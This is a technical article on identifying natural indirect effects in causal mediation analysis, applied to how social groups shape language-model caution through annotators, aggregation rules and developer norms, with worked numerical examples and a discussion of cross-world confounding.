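# Identifying natural indirect effects of group influence on AI behaviour: the assumptions and how they fail

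## What a natural indirect effect is and what identifies it

In causal inference, a natural indirect effect measures how much of one variable's effect on another runs through a chosen variable in between, the *mediator*. Epidemiologists, psychologists and political scientists use such measures when they know that a treatment has an effect and want to know how it produces that effect. The same problem arises when AI systems come to answer certain questions cautiously or not at all, as a social group such as a religious community, a profession or a governing party may want. The route of the group's influence matters because a developer or a legislator can usually act on one route and not on the others.

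A group can influence a model through annotators, the people developers pay to write or rate example answers. Developers train the model on their judgments, so a group that supplies or sways many annotators can shift what the model learns. A group can also act through users, because developers train later versions on user reactions, such as a thumbs-up under an answer. Or it can persuade a regulator to issue a rule that developers must obey. In each case, some of the group's influence may also run outside the channel under study. For example, its members may have written much of the text from which the model first learned, and changing the annotators would not remove that influence.

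### Potential outcomes and the two effects

In a constructed example, the unit is a question put to a language model. The treatment A is 1 if the group wants caution on that question and 0 otherwise. The mediator M is 1 if the annotators' labels favour a cautious answer, and the outcome Y is 1 if the model answers cautiously.

The *potential outcome* Y(a, m) is the answer the question would get if someone set the treatment to a and the mediator to m. Similarly, M(a) is the set of labels the question would get under treatment level a. The data contain only some of these values. If the group wants caution on a question, the data contain M(1) but not M(0), the labels the question would have gotten had the group been indifferent.

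Indirect effects need one more construction, the nested quantity Y(a, M(a')). Here a and a' are two different treatment levels. Y(1, M(0)) is the answer the model would give if the group wanted caution and made itself felt in every other way, while the labels on the question stayed as they would have been under indifference. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, trace the idea to Robins and Greenland, who used nested quantities of this kind in 1992 to split an effect into parts. With E for the average over all units, the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the natural direct effect (NDE) are:

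NIE = E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a, M(a'))]

NDE = E[Y(a, M(a'))] − E[Y(a', M(a'))]

In the NIE, the treatment stays at a and only the mediator changes. In the NDE, the treatment changes and the mediator keeps the value it would have had under a'. When the two effects are added, the term they share cancels in any model, linear or not, which leaves E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a', M(a'))]. This is the total effect, provided that setting the labels to the value they would have taken anyway changes nothing, so that Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a). Statisticians call this condition *composition*.

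The opposite split holds the treatment at a' while the mediator changes, so the indirect effect becomes E[Y(a', M(a))] − E[Y(a', M(a'))]. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001 and gave the natural effects their name, defines the indirect effect this way. Robins calls this the *pure* indirect effect and the version with the treatment held at a the *total* indirect effect. Unless otherwise noted, NIE means the total indirect effect, but the choice matters in the numerical example below.

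A simpler approach would be to fix the mediator at one value for every unit and compare treatment levels. This gives a *controlled direct effect*, E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)], which an experiment that randomises both A and M can estimate. There is no controlled indirect effect because, as Pearl points out, holding variables constant can block the path through the mediator, but there is no variable to hold constant that would block the direct path. The indirect effect therefore has to be defined with the nested quantity, which causes most of the difficulty.

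### The assumptions

We never observe Y(1, M(0)), so we can learn its average from data only under assumptions. Assumptions *identify* an effect if, together with unlimited data, they would determine its value. Identification does not depend on sample size or the choice of regression model. Below, C stands for baseline covariates, which are features of a unit that the treatment does not affect, such as the topic of a question, and ⟂ means "is independent of".

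*Consistency* ties the hypothetical values to the recorded ones:

If A = a, then M = M(a). If also M = m, then Y = Y(a, m).

When the group wants caution on a question, the labels and answer we observe are those that belong to A = 1, however that preference came about. This assumption fails if the way the group holds its preference matters. For example, if campaigning for caution affects a model differently from quietly preferring it, A = 1 does not name a single treatment. The nested quantity also requires that Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a, m) whenever M(a') = m. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, explain that this would fail if the same mediator value led to a different outcome depending on whether someone assigned it or it arose naturally. For example, labels that annotators choose freely may come with comments and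 hesitations that labels dictated by the developer lack.

*Positivity* is the requirement that the data contain the combinations one needs:

P(A = a | C) > 0 and P(M = m | A = a, C) > 0

Every kind of question must include some on which the group wants caution (A = 1) and some on which it does not (A = 0). In both cases, the labels must sometimes favour caution (M = 1) and sometimes not (M = 0). This is the only assumption that an analyst can check against the data. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) show in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* that it is less demanding than usually stated. Suppose the labels always favour caution when the group wants it and vary when it does not. Then no question has A = 1 and M = 0, so the data cannot identify the average of Y(1, M(0)). They can still identify the average of Y(0, M(1)), which needs only questions with A = 0 and M = 1. The data may therefore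 identify only one of the two ways of splitting the total effect into direct and indirect effects.

Next comes the absence of *confounding*, that is, of common causes that make two variables move together. For the treatment the assumption has two parts:

A ⟂ Y(a, m) | C and A ⟂ M(a) | C

Among questions with the same covariates, those on which the group wants caution must not already differ from the rest in how they would be labelled or answered. Questions about drug doses could easily violate this. A patients' association may want caution on them, annotators may be wary of them regardless, and the model's early training data may contain many warnings about them. If C records the topic, we compare questions within the same topic, which removes this problem. Randomising A would prevent all systematic differences of this kind.

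Randomising A does nothing, however, for the link between the mediator and the outcome. There the assumption is:

M ⟂ Y(a, m) | A = a, C

Among cases with the same treatment level and covariates, the labels must be as good as random with respect to how the model would answer. This can fail when some questions sound more alarming than others, because an alarming question can make annotators favour caution and also make the model cautious independently of their labels. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment with this weakness, in which Nelson, Clawson and Oxley randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One framed the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order frame raised the importance that students gave to public order by 0.67 points and lowered their tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points, though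 the second estimate had a standard error of 0.34. The researchers wanted to know whether the first change caused the second, but they had randomised only the newscast, and a student's political ideology could affect both attitudes. Adjusting for covariates can fix this only if the treatment does not affect them. A confounder that the treatment does affect causes a separate problem, which user feedback makes severe.

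The last assumption is *cross-world independence*:

Y(a, m) ⟂ M(a') | C, for a different from a'

Among questions with the same covariates, the labels a question would have drawn if the group were indifferent must be independent of how the model would answer it, with given labels, if the group wanted caution. This is called a cross-world assumption because the group cannot be both indifferent and in favour of caution at once. The assumption may fail because the questions whose labels respond most to the group's wishes may also be the ones on which labels affect the model most. An analysis based only on averages will then get the indirect effect wrong. Steen and Vansteelandt note that no study design can verify or guarantee such an assumption, and Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, call it the most controversial of the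 independence conditions.

### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues pack all the independence conditions into two statements, which they call *sequential ignorability*. With the letters used above, for all levels a and a' (equal or different) and all m:

{Y(a', m), M(a)} ⟂ A | C

Y(a', m) ⟂ M(a) | A = a, C

Imai and colleagues assume that the treatment is as good as random given the baseline covariates, and that the mediator is as good as random given the treatment and those covariates. They also assume consistency and positivity. They consider the assumption about the mediator easier to interpret than Pearl's condition, which directly relates two sets of potential values. They show that when the treatment is randomised, the two sets of assumptions are equivalent if the aim is to identify both versions of the indirect effect.

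The phrase "as good as random" is easier to read, but it hides the cross-world independence that the second statement includes when a' differs from a. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) repeats a warning by Robins and Richardson that an experimenter can enforce the first statement by randomising the treatment, but cannot enforce the second by randomising. Assigning the labels at random does not help, because it overrides M(a), the variable that the second statement concerns.

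### The mediation formula

Under these assumptions, a short calculation lets us compute the average of the unobservable Y(a, M(a')) from data. The steps hold among units with the same covariates C, and Σₘ is a sum over the values of the mediator.

1. E[Y(a, M(a')) | C] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m, C] × P(M(a') = m | C). This splits the units by the value their mediator would take under a', and uses the consistency of the nested quantity to write m in place of M(a').

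2. = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | C] × P(M(a') = m | C). Cross-world independence allows the condition M(a') = m to drop out of the first factor.

3. = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | A = a, C] × P(M(a') = m | A = a', C). Because nothing confounds the treatment, units that actually had A = a can stand in for all units in the first factor, and units with A = a' in the second.

4. = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | A = a, M = m, C] × P(M(a') = m | A = a', C). Because nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome, units that actually had M = m can stand in for all units with A = a.

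5. = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m, C] × P(M = m | A = a', C). Consistency replaces the potential values by the recorded ones, and positivity ensures that the averages exist.

Averaging the last line over the distribution of C gives the *mediation formula*, which weights the outcomes of units at one treatment level by the mediator distribution at the other. The proof by Imai and colleagues derives the same line from sequential ignorability, using its second statement twice, across treatment levels in place of step 2 and within a level in place of step 4. Everything after step 2 is ordinary adjustment for confounders. If cross-world independence is false, the formula can still be computed, but the result is not the average of Y(a, M(a')).

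### A numerical example

Suppose the assumptions hold for the questions put to the model, without any need for covariates, and the data show the following rates.

| | Group wants caution (A = 1) | Group is indifferent (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions whose labels favour caution (M = 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cautious answers when labels favour caution | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cautious answers when labels do not | 0.4 | 0.2 |

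When the group wants caution, the model answers cautiously at a rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. When the group is indifferent, the rate is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.23. The total effect is the difference, 0.45.

The mediation formula for Y(1, M(0)) takes the answer rates from the first column and the labels from the second, which gives an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The NIE with A held at 1 is therefore 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16, and the NDE is 0.52 − 0.23 = 0.29. For the other split, Y(0, M(1)) averages 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27, so the NIE with A held at 0 is 0.27 − 0.23 = 0.04, and the matching direct effect is 0.68 − 0.27 = 0.41. Each pair adds up to the total effect of 0.45. The labels account for about 36 per cent of the group's influence in the first split and about 9 per cent in the second, although both use the same data and assumptions.

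The gap comes from *interaction*, meaning that the labels affect the model more when the group wants caution (A = 1) than when it does not (A = 0). Imai and colleagues show that, with a mediator that takes two values, the NIE is the shift in the labels multiplied by the effect of the labels on the answers. The shift in the labels is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in both versions. The effect of the labels on the answers is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 under A = 1 and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 under A = 0. The NIE is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 under A = 1 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 under A = 0.

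*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) splits the larger indirect effect into the pure indirect effect, here 0.04, and the difference, here 0.12, which it calls a *mediated interaction*. The counterfactual formula in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same value: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) averages 0.68 − 0.27 − 0.52 + 0.23 = 0.12. The total effect is therefore the sum of a direct effect of 0.29, a pure indirect effect of 0.04, and a mediated interaction of 0.12 that requires both the altered labels and the group's other influence.

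So the direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect when both are measured from the same baseline. Pearl's two effects, each measured from A = 0, sum to 0.29 + 0.04 = 0.33, which leaves out the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two together attack a disease that neither affects alone. Measured from the untreated state, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the patient recovers.

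Which version to report depends on the decision. A developer who is thinking of replacing the annotators while leaving the group's other influence in place should use 0.16, the amount of caution that would disappear if the labels were distributed as they would be under indifference. A developer who plans to block every route except the labels should use 0.04, the amount of caution that would still come through them. Pearl defends the indirect effect with an example of this second kind. If the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex and they have no other sign of it, any remaining preference must operate through qualifications.

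Many researchers follow an older practice that hides the choice. They fit two linear regressions, M on A and Y on A and M, and multiply the coefficient on A in the first by the coefficient on M in the second. Imai and colleagues prove that, under sequential ignorability, this product equals the NIE if the linear model without interaction is correct. That model is incorrect here, and with equal numbers of questions at each level of A, the method would return 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, which is neither of the two effects.

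### Units and interference

So far the unit has been a single question, which is convenient because a researcher can put thousands of questions to one model. But writing Y(a, m) for a question assumes that the answer depends only on that question's treatment and labels. When one unit's treatment or mediator changes another unit's outcome, statisticians call this *interference*, and it violates consistency. Nguyen and colleagues mention vaccination as the typical case, since one person's vaccine also protects others.

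Training a model is likely to cause interference because all questions share one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers rely on labels for some questions to change the answers to others. Suppose that caution spills over from the group's questions to the rest, and that the rate of cautious answers on the rest would have been 0.10 instead of 0.23 without any group preference. The comparison within the model still gives 0.68 − 0.23 = 0.45. Compared with a model that the group never influenced, the rate on the group's questions would have risen from nearer 0.10, so the true effect of the whole campaign would be closer to 0.58. The same problem affects the NIE, because the questions with A = 0 no longer show what labels and answers look like without the group.

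One remedy is to treat a whole training run as the unit. A then describes the group's preference over the full list of questions, M the share of labels that favour caution, and Y the share of cautious answers. Runs that share no labels do not interfere with each other. But all the answers from one run now measure a single unit, and runs are expensive, so the sample shrinks from thousands to perhaps a handful. Pearl's obstacle to measuring natural effects directly is that one would have to test the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Training runs have an advantage here because an engineer can start two from the same initial model, although it is harder to return the annotators to their earlier state.

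For a law or a public controversy, the natural unit is the model release, the version that people use. There are even fewer releases, and one developer's releases are rarely independent, since reactions to one version influence the training of the next. An indirect effect estimated across questions within one model may differ in size, or even in sign, from the effect across releases.

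## Annotators: models trained on ratings from different social groups

Annotation is the easiest of these channels to reproduce in a laboratory. Researchers can recruit raters from several groups, train one copy of a model on each group's ratings and compare the copies. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Here the unit is a whole training run. The treatment A is the group that supplied the ratings, the mediator M is the set of ratings, and the outcome Y is a score for the trained model's answers.

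### The experiment

The researchers took prompts about gender from existing test collections and had Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open model without safety filters, answer them. Some prompts included an added instruction, such as to answer as a Republican voter or as an empathetic person. From 37,884 prompt–response pairs they selected 1,761, which they also translated into German. Each participant rated five pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The study collected 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 on each dimension, with about three raters per pair. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the pairs.

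Some of this disagreement followed group lines. In a regression that included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 per cent higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44 per cent higher for Black participants than for White participants. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9 per cent for conservatives, which is the result for sensitivity.) Odds here are the probability of a rating above some point on the scale divided by the probability of one at or below it, and the gaps in probability are smaller than these percentages suggest. If a woman has a 50 per cent chance of rating above that point for toxicity, a comparable man has a 45 per cent chance. For emotional awareness, a 50 per cent chance for a liberal corresponds to 56 per cent for a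 comparable conservative, and a 50 per cent chance for a White participant corresponds to 59 per cent for a comparable Black participant.

The researchers then fine-tuned models separately on each group's ratings, continuing the training of an existing model on a small new dataset. They used seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored every fine-tuned model's answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as present or absent. The table shows the ratings alongside the differences between the models, pooled over all seven.

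| Groups compared | Dimension | Group that gave higher ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, conservative | Emotional awareness | Conservative (odds × 1.27) | Liberal minus conservative: 0.049 |
| White, Black | Emotional awareness | Black (odds × 1.44) | White minus Black: 0.046 |
| Female, male | Toxicity | Female (odds × 1.22) | Female minus male: −0.035 |

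All three differences between models are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.010, 0.001 and 0.002. A difference of 0.049 means the judge found emotional awareness in about five more answers per hundred. The researchers also scored each model on the dimension it was not trained on (toxicity for the liberal and conservative models, for example) and found no significant group differences there.

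### Why higher ratings led to lower scores

Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the responses, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Someone who had seen only the ratings would probably have predicted the opposite.

The training method shows why the average rating is a poor guide. Ali and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a higher-rated answer y⁺ and a lower-rated answer y⁻. Training reduces this quantity:

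loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where s(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before fine-tuning, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when the higher-rated answer becomes more likely relative to the lower-rated one. The ratings affect the loss only by determining which answer counts as y⁺.

Suppose one group rates three answers 2, 3 and 4 for emotional awareness, and a more generous group rates them 3, 4 and 5. The averages differ by one point, but both groups produce the same preference pairs and therefore the same model. A third group that rates the answers 4, 3 and 2 has the same average as the first but pushes the model in the opposite direction. If the average rating is the mediator, M = 3 can therefore lead to two quite different outcomes, and consistency fails. The safest choice of mediator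 is the whole training set.

So generosity alone cannot explain why the models differ. The groups may rank answers differently, with liberal and White raters' rankings closer to GPT-4o-mini's, or some groups' ratings may be noisier. A rater who gives almost every answer a 4 or a 5 barely separates good answers from bad ones. Each participant also saw only five of the 1,761 pairs, so few can have seen two answers to the same prompt, and most training pairs probably compare one person's rating with another's. If one rater is more generous, the worse answer can get the higher rating.

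The other results give the noise explanation some support. Training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional-awareness ratings did (0.083). The judge's score therefore seems to reflect general improvement as well as anything specific to emotion, and inconsistent ratings would produce less general improvement. Conservative raters also agreed with one another less than liberal raters did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.33 for conservative raters and 0.39 for liberal raters. But Black raters agreed more than White raters (0.44 against 0.35), which does not fit the noise explanation. These values are for toxicity, so they are only a rough guide to agreement on emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues published their data, so anyone could count how often two groups order the same answers differently,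 which would help to decide between the explanations.

The choice of judge also matters. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini on 50 responses and found 85 per cent agreement, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 95 per cent. Members of the groups did not rate the finished models, and Black users might find the model trained on Black participants' ratings the more emotionally aware of the two.

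### From ratings to behaviour

The link from ratings to behaviour is experimental, because the researchers decided which ratings each model received. Both copies of a model started from the same parameters and went through the same procedure. Nothing about a group except its ratings could reach the model, so Y(a, m) = Y(a', m) for any training set m. It follows that:

Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a', M(a')) = Y(a')

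The nested quantity on the left is normally unobservable, but here it is the score of the model trained on the other group's ratings. The NDE is zero, the NIE equals the total effect, and the analysis does not need to assume cross-world independence.

The experiment shows how strong the annotation route is in one particular set-up, but not what share of a group's influence runs through it, because all the other routes are removed. Fine-tuning on all participants' ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083. The difference in toxicity between the female and male models is about a seventh of that reduction, while the difference in emotional awareness between the liberal and conservative models is more than half of that increase. By that standard, the choice of group mattered a good deal for emotional awareness and much less for toxicity. All seven models were "uncensored"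 versions that lack the usual safety training, so a commercial model might well respond differently.

The p-values also support a narrower conclusion than they seem to. In each comparison, the seven models learned from the same two training sets, one for each group. Pooling accounts for variation between models, but not for chance in which raters and responses ended up in each set.

This could matter most for the comparison by ethnicity. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so the White training set contained at most 690 of about 3,700 available ratings. A different selection of those ratings might have produced a different model. The researchers could measure this variation by splitting one group's ratings at random, training a model on each half and comparing the two. If these models often differed by 0.04 or 0.05, the reported differences between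 groups would be weak evidence of a group effect.

### From groups to ratings

Researchers cannot assign people to be conservative or Black, so the link from group to ratings is observational. How much this matters depends on the treatment. For a developer deciding whom to recruit, the treatment is recruitment, and the reason the groups rate differently doesn't matter as long as future recruits resemble the participants. But if the question is whether a group's own preferences shape the model, the differences must come from those preferences and not from age, education or country, which can vary with group membership.

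Ali and colleagues gave every participant five pairs of responses at random from a shared pool, so no group systematically got worse responses. This guards against one likely confounder, but the groups still rated different sets of pairs. If two groups each contribute 690 ratings of randomly chosen pairs, only about a third of the pairs in one group's set will also appear in the other's. The training sets therefore differ in the responses they contain as well as in the raters' opinions. These differences would average out over many repetitions, but the experiment was run only once.

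Country is harder to rule out. Participants in Germany took a separate survey and rated translations. The regression adjusts for country, but the researchers report balancing the training sets only by number of ratings. If most Black participants lived in the United States while White participants came from both countries, the White–Black difference between models would partly reflect country or language. The regression offers some reassurance, since country had little effect on ratings of emotional awareness (odds ratio 1.08, p = 0.33). Selection is another concern, because the researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and removed about a quarter of the recruits for inattention, haste or suspicious response patterns. If these exclusions were more common in one group, its remaining members would represent it less well.

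Even without these problems, demographic groups would be weak predictors of what any one person thinks of a text. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict individual ratings in five datasets. The datasets contain 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people in the United States, covering judgments such as offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. The model received the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an ID number for the annotator. For annotators with other ratings in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. For new annotators, demographics brought almost no improvement. Most of the gain from demographics among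 the annotators already in the training data came from people with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use as an ID.

These results are compatible with the average gaps between groups. Knowing that a chance is 56 per cent rather than 50 hardly helps to predict a single rating, but a difference of that size can add up over thousands of labels. Orlikowski and colleagues also had no data on politics, and they cite earlier work in which demographics predicted ratings better than identification numbers did. Still, if members of a group differ this much from one another, the labels in a training set from 138 people depend heavily on who was chosen.

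Developers can try to reweight an unbalanced pool of annotators. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested one way to do this in a simulation with 3,000 tweets and two invented types of annotator, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. In a balanced pool, each type supplied half of the labels. When the more sensitive type supplied only a third or a quarter of them, the trained classifiers gave less accurate probabilities, and the error grew with the gap between the types. Copying the under-represented type's labels until the pool was balanced brought the error back to about its original level. The results were unclear for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data.

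In the simulation, the classifiers' F1 score, which measures only yes-or-no decisions, hardly changed with the make-up of the pool. A researcher who records only whether a model refuses a request could therefore miss a change in how likely it is to refuse. Copying works well as a remedy when the two types are defined to be different and all members of a type are alike. With real groups, it multiplies the views of the few members who happen to be in the pool.

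### How aggregation changes the effect of the labels

Developers also decide what to do when annotators disagree, and this changes how strongly the labels affect the model. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement, pooling all participants:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating as a separate example | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
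| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The amount of data explains part of this. Raters were unanimous on only about 15 per cent of the pairs, so the last method leaves very little to train on. But the amount of data doesn't explain why averaging did far better than majority voting, since both leave one label per pair. Majority voting probably discards useful information from outvoted raters.

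Other technical choices changed how much toxicity fell. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two points, the drop shrank from 0.242 to 0.198. They also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the model produce several answers and rewards the better ones. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, this method lowered toxicity by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO.

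The NIE grows with the effect of the labels on the answers. A group can therefore shift the raw ratings by the same amount at two companies but have different indirect effects, if one company takes majority votes and the other keeps every rating. An estimate of annotators' influence in one pipeline may not apply to another.

Aggregation can also change how much a minority group shifts the labels. In a constructed example, three people rate each answer independently, and one of them belongs to the group. The group's preference raises the chance that this member calls an answer toxic from 0.2 to 0.6. If the developer keeps all ratings, the expected share of "toxic" ratings rises by 0.4/3 = 0.13, however the other two rate the answer. Under majority voting, the member decides the label only when the other two disagree. If each of them calls the answer toxic with probability 0.1, they disagree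 in 18 per cent of cases, and the chance of a "toxic" label rises by 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.07. If that probability is 0.5, they disagree half the time and the rise is 0.20. Majority voting therefore gives the group less influence than keeping all ratings when the other raters usually agree, and more when they often disagree.

### When the developer's norms shape both labels and answers

In a company, the people who direct the annotators also shape the model in other ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) examines the roles annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training models on human judgments. In one role, *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. Designers who see annotators this way have no reason to accept a label they disagree with.

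Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also applied a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement with them when choosing annotators. By contrast, Anthropic researchers in the same year did not select annotators for agreement and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

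Screening annotators for agreement with the designers can weaken a group's influence on the labels. If a group tends to disagree with the designers, the members who pass are those who disagree least, so their labels understate the group's view. Ali and colleagues screened participants for attention but not for agreement, so the gaps they found may be larger than those in a commercial workforce. Screening can also make comparisons between groups misleading. Suppose the designers lean liberal and agreement with them depends on both politics and experience with the task. Inexperienced conservatives will usually fail the test, while inexperienced liberals may pass. The conservatives who pass will then be more experienced on average than the liberals who pass, so a comparison of the two groups will partly measure experience.

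Instructions can further limit how much annotators' group membership affects their ratings. Coyne contrasts the question "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" The first leaves annotators little room to express their own group's view, while the second invites them to do so. Many instructions are vaguer than either. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it was unclear whose standard applied. Two annotators could give the same label, one because they guessed that company policy required it and the other because they believed it was right, and only the second label would change if the group's preference changed.

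The same norms can reach the model without passing through the annotators. Developers filter what goes into a model and what comes out. In Constitutional AI, they write principles that a model applies to answers in place of human raters. The developer's norms (N) can therefore affect both M and Y, and if the analysis omits N, the estimated effect of the labels will include some of the norms' effect.

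A constructed example shows how large the error can be. The developer has a norm of caution for half of the questions, and the group's wishes are random with respect to that norm. The labels favour caution at these rates:

| | Group wants caution (A = 1) | Group is indifferent (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's norm calls for caution (N = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No such norm (N = 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The probability of a cautious answer is 0.2, plus 0.1 if the labels favour caution, plus 0.5 if the norm favours caution, plus 0.1 if the group wants caution. In both rows, the group shifts the probability that the labels favour caution by 0.4. The true NIE is therefore 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, the NDE is 0.1, and the total effect is 0.14.

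An analyst who has no data on the norm sees average label rates of 0.7 and 0.3. Among questions on which the group wants caution, the norm applies to 0.9/1.4 = 64 per cent of those with cautious labels but 0.1/0.6 = 17 per cent of the rest. Cautious labels therefore appear to raise the rate of cautious answers by about 0.34, although their true effect is 0.1. The mediation formula gives 0.4 × 0.34, or about 0.135, which attributes 97 per cent of the group's influence to the labels when the true share is 29 per cent. Randomising the group's wishes did not prevent this error. Coyne describes a related mistake about responsibility. When a company presents its annotators as independent judges while its designers keep control, blame for harmful outputs seems to pass to the annotators, although the designers retain most of the responsibility.

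If the developer would have held the same norm whatever the group wanted, N is a baseline confounder. The analyst can add it to the covariates C and compare questions under the same norm, which in the example gives the correct 0.04. This requires a record of the norm, such as old versions of the annotators' guide. It also requires positivity, which fails if the guide is so strict that every annotator gives the same label.

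Now suppose the group campaigns for caution on medical questions, and the developer responds by rewriting both the annotators' guide and the rules for the model's answers. The campaign has changed N, which in turn changes the labels and the answers. N is therefore a treatment-induced confounder, L. The analyst cannot leave it out or simply add it to C, for the reasons shown in the case of user feedback.

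Dates help to tell the two situations apart but are not conclusive. A developer may write a cautious guide before a campaign because it expects one, or revise the guide afterwards for unrelated reasons. The test is whether the norm would have been the same if the group had been indifferent. The answer also depends on the choice of treatment. If A is the group's share of the annotators, the norm comes first, since the developer uses it to select annotators, and it confounds A as well as M. If A is the group's public campaign, the same norm may be one of its consequences. Likewise, the aggregation rule becomes part of a minority group's influence if a developer gives up majority voting because that group complained.

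## How cross-world independence can fail without ordinary confounding

A developer's norm that shapes both labels and answers is an ordinary confounder. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show that cross-world independence can fail even without such confounders. In their main example, the assumption fails although nothing confounds any pair of variables. Researchers often mistakenly treat the assumption as safe once they have ruled out ordinary confounders, including those that the treatment itself affects.

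### Knee surgery and walking speed

The treatment is knee replacement surgery (A = 1) or no surgery (A = 0) in people over 50. The mediator is walking speed, normal (M = 1, above 0.8 metres per second) or slow (M = 0), and the outcome is quality of life. Andrews and Didelez suppose that a genetic marker U damages the knee joint and slows walking. Surgery replaces the joint and so ends this effect. But U also impairs healing, so carriers who have surgery are more likely to develop scars that lower their quality of life. The scars do not slow their walking, and U does nothing else. No known gene has all these properties, though earlier studies found that genes influence both walking speed and scarring.

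Without surgery, U affects walking speed, and affects quality of life only through walking speed. With surgery, U affects quality of life but not walking speed. U therefore doesn't confound the relationship between the two in either group, and all the single-world assumptions hold. But a patient's walking speed without surgery, M(0), is evidence of whether the patient carries U, so it helps predict Y(1, m), the patient's quality of life after surgery with walking speed set to m. Because Y(1, m) and M(0) are dependent, cross-world independence fails. Andrews and Didelez call U a *cross-world confounder*.

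The size of the resulting error has a simple form when the mediator takes two values. Let D = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the effect of the mediator on a unit's outcome under treatment. Then Y(1, M(0)) equals Y(1, 0), plus D if M(0) = 1. Taking averages gives:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 0)] + E[M(0)] × E[D] + Cov(M(0), D)

The mediation formula includes the first two terms but omits the covariance, so it overstates the NIE by Cov(M(0), D) if the covariance is positive and understates it if the covariance is negative. This error arises only when U changes D, the mediator's effect on Y. If U shifts Y(1, 1) and Y(1, 0) by the same amount, D stays the same and the formula is still correct, even though cross-world independence is false.

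Andrews and Didelez measured this error in a simulation with 327,680 combinations of parameter values. For each combination, they generated a million patients, including the outcomes that no real study could observe, and compared the true effects with the mediation formula's results. When quality of life was a continuous score with a baseline of 40 to 60 points, the error reached 3.3 points in either direction. They describe this as about three residual standard deviations, or three times the typical variation in the outcome that the model leaves unexplained. But their published code sets that standard deviation to √10, or about 3.2 points, which would make the largest error about one standard deviation.

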